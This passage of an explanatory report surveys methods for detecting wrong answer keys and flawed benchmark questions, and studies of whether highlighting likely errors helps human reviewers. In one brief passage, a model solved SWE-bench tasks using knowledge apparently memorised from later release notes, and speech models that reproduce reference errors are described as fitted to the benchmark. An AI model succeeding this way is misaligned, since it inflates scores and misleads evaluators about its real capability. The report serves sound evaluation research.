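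A human reviewer may add more variety than another model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The papers had no planted errors. Criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, but the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

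Every reviewer in a pool adds false alarms and duplicates as well as correct detections. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, compared with 512 from the best system alone. Using all 11 instead of the best one caught 22 more planted errors but produced 3,129 more comments, about 142 for each extra error caught. Merging duplicates would shorten the list, and some of the comments probably identify real flaws that Litvak didn't plant. Most of the gain came from the first few systems added, so someone with limited time could use two or three instead of all 11.

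## Can the same methods find errors in labels and benchmark questions?

Researchers testing a model usually compare its outputs with an *answer key*, a stored list of labels or answers, instead of having a person judge every output. The key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions written by experts, and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

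A wrong key turns correct outputs into apparent failures, and this matters more as models improve. Suppose a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions for comparing models, has 1,000 questions. The key is wrong for 30 of them, and no model gets credit on those:

| Model's error rate on the 970 sound questions | Real errors | Failures on the other 30 | Share of all failures that involve a wrong key |
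|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 291 | 30 | 9% |
| 5% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

When a strong model fails a problem on every attempt, the fault may lie in the benchmark or its grading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 problems that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, drawn from three physics benchmarks. The model was actually wrong on four. For the other 148, either the question or answer key was defective or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

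Methods for finding wrong answer keys use the same clues as methods for finding wrong outputs, mainly disagreement and low confidence. But here, a disagreement between the model and the key is treated as evidence that the key is wrong.

### Eight messages and two thresholds

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described a way to check labels using a classifier trained on those same labels:

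1. Split the data into parts, train the classifier on all parts but one, and let it predict labels for the part left out. Repeat this for each part, so that no item's probabilities come from a classifier that has already learned that item's label.
2. For each class, take all the items with that label and average the probabilities that the classifier gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
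3. Find each item's likely label, which is the most probable class among those whose threshold the item reaches. Count the items in a table of given labels against likely labels, leaving out any that reach no threshold.
4. Flag the items whose likely label differs from the given one. Rank them by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, lowest first.

Suppose the mailbox's owner has labeled eight messages by hand:

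| Message | Owner's label | Probability of "invoice" | Probability of "receipt" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Invoice | 95% | 5% | Invoice |
| B | Invoice | 90% | 10% | Invoice |
| C | Invoice | 90% | 10% | Invoice |
| D | Invoice | 25% | 75% | Receipt |
| E | Receipt | 30% | 70% | Receipt |
| F | Receipt | 38% | 62% | Receipt |
| G | Receipt | 54% | 46% | Receipt |
| H | Receipt | 98% | 2% | Invoice |

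The threshold for "invoice" is the average of 95, 90, 90 and 25, or 75%. For "receipt" it is the average of 70, 62, 46 and 2, or 45%. The count matrix is then:

| | Likely invoice | Likely receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled invoice | 3 | 1 |
| Labeled receipt | 1 | 3 |

Messages D and H are off the diagonal. H ranks first because its margin is −96 points, compared with −50 for D. The thresholds prevent G from being flagged. The classifier gives G a 54% probability of "invoice" and 46% of "receipt", so simply comparing the owner's label with the most probable one would flag it. But this classifier tends to give real invoices much higher probabilities than that, and 46% is typical for receipts.

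The full method also rescales each row of the matrix to match the number of items with that row's label, because some items reach no threshold. This gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning on ten widely used test sets. Five online workers looked at each flagged item, or at each item in a random sample of the flags for the two largest sets. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. Four of the sets show how much the results varied:

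| Test set | Items | Flags | Confirmed | Precision | Labels found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.9% |
| Newsgroup posts (20news) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.1% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Nobody checked the unflagged items, so the true share could be higher and the method's recall is unknown. Confirming an error also doesn't always reveal the correct label. Most workers agreed on the label that the method suggested for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. Some false flags were unusual items with correct labels, such as a picture labeled as an airplane that shows a runway from inside the cockpit.

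Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on an item's true class. Leopard images may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but each leopard image must be equally likely to get a given wrong label. Labeling all receipts from one shop as invoices breaks this assumption. The classifier learns the same mistake, so the wrong labels look right. Outlier detection has the same problem when the majority of the data is wrong.

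Larger image models seem to learn such systematic errors more readily. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the images with wrong labels, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when scored against the original labels but less accurate when scored against the corrected labels.

### Questions that good models get wrong

Many benchmark questions come without training data, but public leaderboards record which models answered them correctly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use these records to find bad questions. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. This loses nothing only if the score captures everything that the separate answers reveal about the model's ability. If it does, and if answers to different questions are independent for models of equal ability, then a single ability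 explains the results and

P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Psychologists call this the *Rasch model*. It implies that a more able model has a better chance on every question, so results on any two questions should rise and fall together. Three statistics for each question should therefore not be negative:

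- The *item-total correlation* compares results on the question with the models' total scores.
- The average *tetrachoric correlation* compares the question with each of the others. It treats each right or wrong result as a sign of whether some continuous, hidden quantity passed a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden quantities correlate.
- The *scalability coefficient* adds up the question's covariances with all the others and divides by the variation to expect from chance.

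Consider six models and three questions. The key is right for the first question and wrong for the other two:

| Model's overall score | Sound question | Wrong key, two models agree with it | Wrong key, no model agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | credit | no credit | no credit |
| 80% | credit | no credit | no credit |
| 70% | credit | no credit | no credit |
| 50% | no credit | credit | no credit |
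| 40% | no credit | no credit | no credit |
| 30% | no credit | credit | no credit |
| Item-total correlation | 0.93 | −0.65 | undefined |

The negative correlation reveals the defect in the second question. The third question is just as defective, but all models got the same result on it, and a correlation can't be calculated without variation. These statistics therefore find a wrong answer key only if some models are marked correct for giving its answer.

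Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark to a reviewer who knew the subject, such as a native Thai speaker for a set of Thai exams. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real flaws. In one Thai question, software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option. An AI safety question used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds instead got better scores.

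The method also outperformed two simpler measures of disagreement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The study's expert found 16 more invalid questions. Each of the three statistics found many of the known errors at first but then fewer and fewer, and none found them all.

To save experts' time, Truong and colleagues had a language model review questions first. Given a question, its answer key and several models' answers, the model judges whether the question is valid and, if not, whether the problem is ambiguity, a wrong key or faulty grading. An expert then checks the model's short explanation. The researchers tested this with OpenAI's o1 on 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of them invalid, and report 98% precision. Precision in the usual sense can't be 98% with so few invalid questions, so the figure may be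 the share of all judgments that were right. About 28 of the 30 invalid questions had grading faults, such as a program that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". The test therefore shows that a model can recognize equivalent answers, but because only about one of the 100 questions had a wrong key, it provides almost no evidence about finding wrong keys.

### When a sound question looks broken

The assumption of a single ability can fail if a benchmark tests several skills. For this case Truong and colleagues give an approximation in which the covariance between questions j and k has the same sign as

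λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

The list λ shows how much a question depends on each skill, and Σ contains the covariances of the skills across models. If one question depends only on chemistry and another only on Thai grammar, the expression has the same sign as the covariance between those two skills. Suppose the models that are best at Thai tend to be weak at chemistry, and a benchmark has 95 chemistry questions and five on Thai. The five Thai questions will correlate negatively with nearly all the others, and the method will flag them even if they contain no errors. This doesn't happen if the skills are positively correlated and being better at a skill never makes a model less likely to answer a question correctly.

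Chance can also produce false flags. If 39 of 40 models answer an easy question correctly and the one that gets it wrong has an above-average score, the item-total correlation is negative. Strong models may also share a misconception, which makes a correct answer key look wrong. Using more models from more developers makes both problems less likely. In tests on GSM8K, precision among the top 50 flags rose with the number and variety of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

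### City names as wrong answers

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, need only a few models because they change the questions. They replace the wrong options of a multiple-choice question with names of unrelated cities and look at the probabilities that three small models give each option. This should make the right answer obvious, so a question that models still get wrong is worth checking.

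Across 4,000 questions from four benchmarks, this left 30 failures to review. The city names caused 21 of them. Fifteen of these were questions like "Which of these is *not* a mammal?", to which any city is a correct answer, and in the other six a city happened to be a plausible answer. The remaining nine questions had possible flaws, including three wrong answer keys.

Experts had already reviewed 373 of the questions for another project and found nine flawed:

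| Method | Flags | Flawed questions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City names | 2 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| City names plus a language model that looks for unclear wording | 11 | 4 | 36% | 44% |

Nine flaws are too few to estimate recall reliably, since finding two of them is compatible with a true recall of about 3% to 60%. But there is a reason to expect low recall for wrong keys in particular. If Mars is marked as the correct answer to "Which planet is the largest?" and the other options have been replaced with Lisbon, Toronto and Osaka, a model will choose Mars, and the question will pass despite its wrong key.

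### From 8,831 questions to 1,569

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, combined several signals to clean up 18 benchmarks of questions about images. They first removed questions that models could answer without the image and those that nearly every model got right, which left 8,831. Twelve models had answered each question eight times, and five rules picked out suspicious patterns:

| Pattern in the answers | What it may indicate |
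|---|---|
| No model ever gives the keyed answer | Wrong key |
| More than half of the answers agree on something else | Wrong key |
| The most common answer is less than 1.5 times as common as the next | Ambiguous question |
| No answer has half of the votes, or there are at least ten different answers | Ambiguous question |
| The scoring program can't find an answer in more than half of the responses | Faulty scoring |

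The first rule covers the case in which the correlation is undefined. Together, the rules flagged 5,477 questions, or 62%, because models also disagree and fail on questions that are merely hard. Five models then judged each flagged question, saw one another's verdicts and judged again. If at least three found the same kind of problem, the question went to human experts, who confirmed that 1,569 questions, or 29% of those flagged, were flawed and removed them. The experts didn't review the questions that the five models had cleared, so the number of flawed questions that remain is unknown. Letting the models see one another's verdicts may also have spread mistakes among them.

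Failure by every model was weak evidence of a defect here. Of the 695 questions in the original collection that none of the 12 models ever answered correctly, 27.8% were defective. In the three sets of physics problems, repeated failure by a single model indicated a defective question, key or grader 97% of the time. The models' strength probably accounts for much of the difference. When a model can solve almost every question, its remaining failures suggest errors in the key. But the best model still scores only about 67% on the cleaned set of image questions, so many of the failures on image questions are real.

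### When the expert was wrong

Models can now expose mistakes by leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a reference solution by a physicist who works in the area. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the physicists looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The agreement is good evidence that Astra was right, because the answers are numbers that nobody could guess, although an expert who rechecks a solution after seeing the model's answer isn't working independently.

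Questions written by mathematicians had similar errors. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, FrontierMath's publisher, Epoch AI, revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

When a program generates an answer key, one mistake in the program can make many answers wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of tax problems for which the program ignored an instruction that one amount can't fall below zero. Applying the rule changed 27 of 300 answers. A model that followed the written instructions would have lost credit on those problems.

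In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of software tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs for models to fix, and three experts reviewed each task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name.

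OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the first set of judgments and 87% by the second. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

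### Errors that nobody looks for

Most of these reviews start from a model's failures, so they miss an error in the answer key if the model gives the same wrong answer. This can happen when the model has seen the benchmark during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option it had learned from the software's later release notes. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tests speech recognition models for matching errors. A panel of models finds places where the reference transcript is wrong, and a model that reproduces those errors instead of what the speaker said has probably been fitted to the benchmark.

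Reviewing only failures also biases the corrected score upward. Suppose a model answers 920 of the 970 sound questions correctly. On the 30 with a wrong key, it gives the true answer 24 times and matches the wrong key six times. Its original score is 92.6%. If reviewers check all the failures and give credit for the 24 true answers, the score rises to 95.0%. The model's true score is only 94.4%, because the six answers that matched a wrong key still count as correct.

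The bias can also affect comparisons between models. For four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. On one of these, PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of three models (26.5%) to first (90.2%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46.5% to 89.9%. Much of the rise must come from replacing a grading program that had rejected correct answers from all three models. But the review also gave GPT-5.6-Sol an advantage, because it removed flawed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and kept any that only its rivals had failed. Its final lead of 0.3 points over Gemini is small enough for this advantage to matter.

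Outputs that passed a benchmark's tests need checking too. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three software projects to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. A maintainer may reject a working fix for its style, so a rejection doesn't always mean the tests were wrong. But in SWE-Bench Pro, engineers found that the main problem with 9.4% of tasks was that their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

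In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) guarded against this bias when they reviewed a bioengineering benchmark. They gave reviewers 40 multiple-choice questions, a mix of those that models answered best and those they answered worst, without saying which were which. The reviewers flagged 21 for revision or removal.

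## Do people catch more errors when likely errors are marked?

Researchers have tested most of these methods against an answer key, without human readers. But a mark helps only if the person who sees it catches an error they would otherwise have missed. In the 48-person study of a classifier for newsgroup messages, people found nearly twice as many failures with confidence marks as without. The results for generated text and code are less consistent.

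### Checking without marks

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with each error, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one erroneous reply, yet 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

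People do somewhat better when asked to judge every output. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on the five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted.

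The experts rejected 44% of the 26 planted scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest error possible on the 1-to-5 scale. They had already watched the video and scored it themselves, which should have made the errors easier to notice. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately with each other.

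Dong and colleagues also point out that experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. The low rate for planted errors isn't necessarily a problem, because an expert who recognizes a bad AI score should keep their own.

Checking can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistake usually reads well, unlike a misheard word, which often makes no sense in its sentence. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, and clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

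### Marking what programmers will change

In an early experiment on marking generated code, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without marks, one with marks on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one with marks on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

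The edit predictions came from nine other programmers who had corrected the same Codex solutions before the experiment, six per task. The predicted chance of an edit was the share of those six who had changed, deleted or commented out the token. The interface marked a token if at least four of the six had edited it, which highlighted 203 characters across the three tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues then set the threshold for low-probability marks so that these marks covered almost the same amount of code, 205 characters.

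The two kinds of mark fell in very different places. One solution, for converting numbers to base 7, added an unwanted zero to every result. The edit marks highlighted only that zero, while the low-probability marks highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". Low-probability marks also tended to appear on new variable names, where many choices would have worked equally well.

| Measure | No marks | Low-probability marks | Likely-edit marks |
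|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a ten-minute limit | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed by the finished code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit marks than with low-probability marks. They were also faster with likely-edit marks than with no marks, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The time limit may have hidden part of the difference, because about 70% of attempts ran out of time with no marks or low-probability marks, compared with 44% with likely-edit marks. The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant.

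People were also more likely to edit a token when it was marked as a likely edit. They changed 65% of these tokens when they were marked and 47% when nothing was marked. Marking low-probability tokens made little difference. People changed 26% of them when they were marked and 23% when nothing was marked.

The experiment shows what good marks can do, but not that a program can produce them for new code, because people had already corrected the same solutions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a more general edit model on records of how programmers change the suggestions they receive. Even with good marks, some participants were unsure what to do. One complained of not knowing whether to delete the marked code or add to it.

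### Red words and eight medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues tested marks on text, including the word scores that made "physicist" look more doubtful than the wrong year in the Marie Curie example. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer from the language model GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

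The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One group saw the answer without marks, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The last group saw the text with uncertain words highlighted in red, darker for higher scores.

| Display | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
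|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scored reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Red words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People who saw red words agreed with the AI significantly more often than people who saw no marks. The differences in accuracy weren't significant. The figures in the middle columns are less certain, because the paper's text and table differ by up to about five points. In both, people who saw red words agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

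More agreement didn't improve accuracy because only half of the AI's answers were right. With red words, people accepted about six more of every 100 right answers and about six more of every 100 wrong ones, so the effects canceled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same shift would have raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, even though people would have accepted more of its errors. An experiment that measures only overall accuracy could therefore make marks look useful when they only make people trust the AI more.

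With the scored reasoning steps, by contrast, people clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have replaced outside checking. People weren't more willing to accept the AI's answers, but they were less confident in their own. Their accuracy was about the same even though they checked less, which suggests that checking wasn't very effective here. One participant who said they had checked the answers carefully and were very confident in the results got only half of them right.

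### A contradiction in plain sight

Some wrong answers contain signs that they are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions and showed them an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
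|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People often preferred the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, at least when there was no explanation.

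Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 70% of these wrong answers, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

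Most people accepted the wrong answer even when a contradiction was visible. They accepted 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction seems mainly to have canceled the explanation's persuasive effect. Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions, but they didn't test this.

Links had a similar limit, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't, though those who opened links may also have been more careful in general. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate, so many people accepted the wrong answer when better evidence was available through a link.

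### Spending five checks

Marks may be more useful when people know they can't check everything. Mei and colleagues built a system called U-Lens that lists the most doubtful details in a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it to prepare background material for a teammate. They could make only five checks, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. Each person also did a similar task with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

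People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct details with the simpler display, but only 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate about what they had checked and what remained doubtful.

Of the details they checked, people judged 72.5% correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the sentence labels, but the difference wasn't significant. With U-Lens, almost all five checks went to real errors, but people reached the right conclusion on only about 3.6 of them. Once U-Lens had directed people to the errors, much of the remaining difficulty was in recognizing them. The study had no group without marks, so we can't tell how much either display helped compared with reading unmarked text.

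*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists other trials of highlighting, including one on shopping for cars and one on law school admission questions. The car study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), is the clearest success for marks in generated text. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see color-coded highlighting on information that might be wrong. Those participants spotted wrong information much more often and made more accurate choices.

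The other trial, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), was less encouraging. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from the law school admission test or estimated quantities in images, first alone and then after seeing a language model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, highlighting or another intervention. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to follow the model.

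### What happens to the rest of the text

Several U-Lens users said they paid less attention to unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another instead spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked parts. Zhang and colleagues warned of such neglect, but these remarks come from interviews and don't measure it.

The programming experiment provides some behavioral evidence. With likely-edit marks, people left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens when there were no marks. This looks like neglect of unmarked code, but the 79% includes the tokens that most needed changing. The reported averages imply that about 23% of tokens had likely-edit marks, and people left 53.5% of those same tokens unchanged when nothing was marked. The figure for the remaining tokens without marks is therefore

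(79.3% − 0.23 × 53.5%) / 0.77 ≈ 87%

People therefore edited the unmarked code about as much as they would have without marks. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks varied slightly between conditions and an edit isn't always a correction.

The base 7 task also contained an error outside the mark. Deleting the marked zero made the code pass the tests participants could run, but the code would still fail in one special case. Three of 9 people missed this error with likely-edit marks, 3 of 10 with low-probability marks and 2 of 11 without marks. The three with likely-edit marks submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without marks. The numbers are too small to show whether the mark made people stop looking for other errors.

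Research on automation provides stronger evidence that people can miss what a system doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but sometimes failed to report an event. People with the computer missed more of those events than people without it. Readers of marked text could likewise miss unmarked errors, although text, unlike instrument readings, doesn't change while they look elsewhere.

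### When marks become noise

People can also learn to ignore marks. One programmer said the low-probability marks appeared every two or three lines, "so I completely ignored it". Another noticed that they were on things the model had gotten right. Consistent with these remarks, programmers changed the marked tokens hardly more often than they would have without marks.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this reaction more directly in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, where people responded to a mix of real and false alarms. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If half were real, they responded to about half.

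This strategy misses many errors when people can't tell real alarms from false ones before checking. About 25% of the mail flagger's 650 flags are correct. An owner who checked a random 25% of the flags would find about 40 errors and leave about 120 marked errors in place, although the unchecked flags would still be the best place to look.

Ignoring marks can be sensible if they carry little information. The low-probability marks on code were mostly on correct tokens, so the programmer who ignored them probably lost little. But someone who has learned to ignore poor marks may keep ignoring them after the system improves.

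### Trusting the mark instead of the evidence

The flight experiment also tested whether people would follow the computer when it was wrong. They often did, even though its recommendations contradicted their training and other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable. Similarly, a reader who sees that a sentence has a low uncertainty score could decide not to open a source that contradicts the sentence.

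Marks can also lead people to change things that were right. In the 2001 text-editing study, some users changed correct selections to get rid of the red highlighting. Editing only what a system marks is fast, but it relies on the marks being right.

People don't always defer, however. U-Lens users followed its main suggestion for how to check a detail in 43 of 90 cases. Most said they based their final judgment on the evidence they found, and some trusted Wikipedia over another model's answer. The task may have encouraged this, since users had to write down a reason for every judgment.

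People may also defer to an AI for reasons that a short experiment doesn't capture. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which planted misinformation in an editing task, notes that the task carried little risk. In medicine, law or finance, people might accept an AI's output to protect themselves from blame. Marking likely errors could strengthen that motive, because reviewers could say that the system didn't flag a mistake, or weaken it, because missing a warning would be harder to excuse.

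### When marks do more good than harm

Marks can reduce the total number of errors caught if they draw too much attention away from the rest. Let R be the share of errors that carry a mark, m the share of marked errors that the reader catches, and u the share of unmarked errors that the reader catches. Then

share of errors caught = R × m + (1 − R) × u

SpanUQ marked 55% of the factual errors in its test. Suppose a reader without marks would catch a third of all errors, like the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages. These are the results for 100 errors under different assumptions about how the reader responds to marks:

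| Reader | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no marks | – | – | 33 |
| Catches 60% of marked errors and still reads the rest as carefully | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| Catches 60% of marked errors and 10% of the others | 33 | 4 or 5 | 38 |
| Catches 40% of marked errors and 10% of the others | 22 | 4 or 5 | 27 |

The last reader would have done better without marks. If the reader catches only 10% of unmarked errors, marks help only when the reader catches more than about 52% of marked ones.

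The programming experiment gives the best evidence on what a mark should predict, because the code and the amount of highlighting were the same for both kinds of mark. Marks on likely edits helped more than marks on improbable words. The red words in the medical study were based on the same kind of probability as the unhelpful marks on code, and they didn't improve accuracy either. The medical researchers also hadn't calibrated their probability scores.

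An accurate mark does little for a reader who can't check the answer. Programmers could run tests, and car buyers could look up a specification, but few people without medical training can settle a difficult medical question in a few minutes. Even experts have this problem outside their own subject. In one of the teaching videos, the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I of meiosis, when it replicates before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. Unlike a red background behind "prophase I", the AI judge's written objection named the stage at which replication occurs, which gave the experts something specific to look up.

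The best number of marks is less clear. U-Lens users liked having about a dozen points to consider, and some complained that the simpler display labeled too many sentences as doubtful. But U-Lens also offered explanations and suggested checks, so the shorter list may not be why it worked better. In the medical study, people who saw red words could raise the threshold to see fewer, but some still called them "visual noise", while others found them a useful guide. In the programming experiment, both displays highlighted about 200 characters, so the amount of highlighting can't explain why one worked better. The likely-edit marks were concentrated on the task with the most errors, while the low-probability marks were scattered across all three tasks.

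## How much should people review, and when can they stop?

A check is worth making if it is likely to save more than it costs. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, v the value of catching the error, and c the cost of checking. The rule is then to check the output if

p × v > c

Suppose a check costs $1 of someone's time (c) and an uncaught error costs $20 (v). The break-even probability of an error is c / v, or 5%. Checking an output with a 10% chance of being wrong saves $2 on average, which is more than the check costs. With a 2% chance, the average saving is only 40 cents, so the check isn't worth doing.

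This assumes that a person who checks a wrong output always corrects it. If they correct it with probability s, the threshold rises to c / (s × v), so fewer outputs are worth checking. The threshold is 6.25% for someone who corrects 80% of errors and 15% for someone who catches only a third, like the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages.

### An unlikely error can come first

Some errors cost much more than others, and this can reverse the order of review. Here are three made-up outputs of a mail sorter, each of which takes $1 to check:

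| Message | Chance it is in the wrong folder | Cost if nobody notices | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 40% | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Receipt for expenses | 20% | $10 | $2.00 |
| Invoice with a late fee | 3% | $200 | $6.00 |

A confidence ranking puts the newsletter first, but the newsletter isn't worth checking. The invoice should come first, although it is probably in the right folder.

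When time is short and some checks take longer than others, it is best to start with the checks that have the highest expected saving per minute. A two-minute check that saves $2 on average should come before a ten-minute check that saves $6.

Deciding where to stop reviewing is harder than deciding where to start. A confidence score can rank outputs well even if its percentages are wrong, but the cost rule needs an accurate probability of error to compare with 5%. If a sorter is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, its owner will stop too early.

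### Twenty checks without a failure

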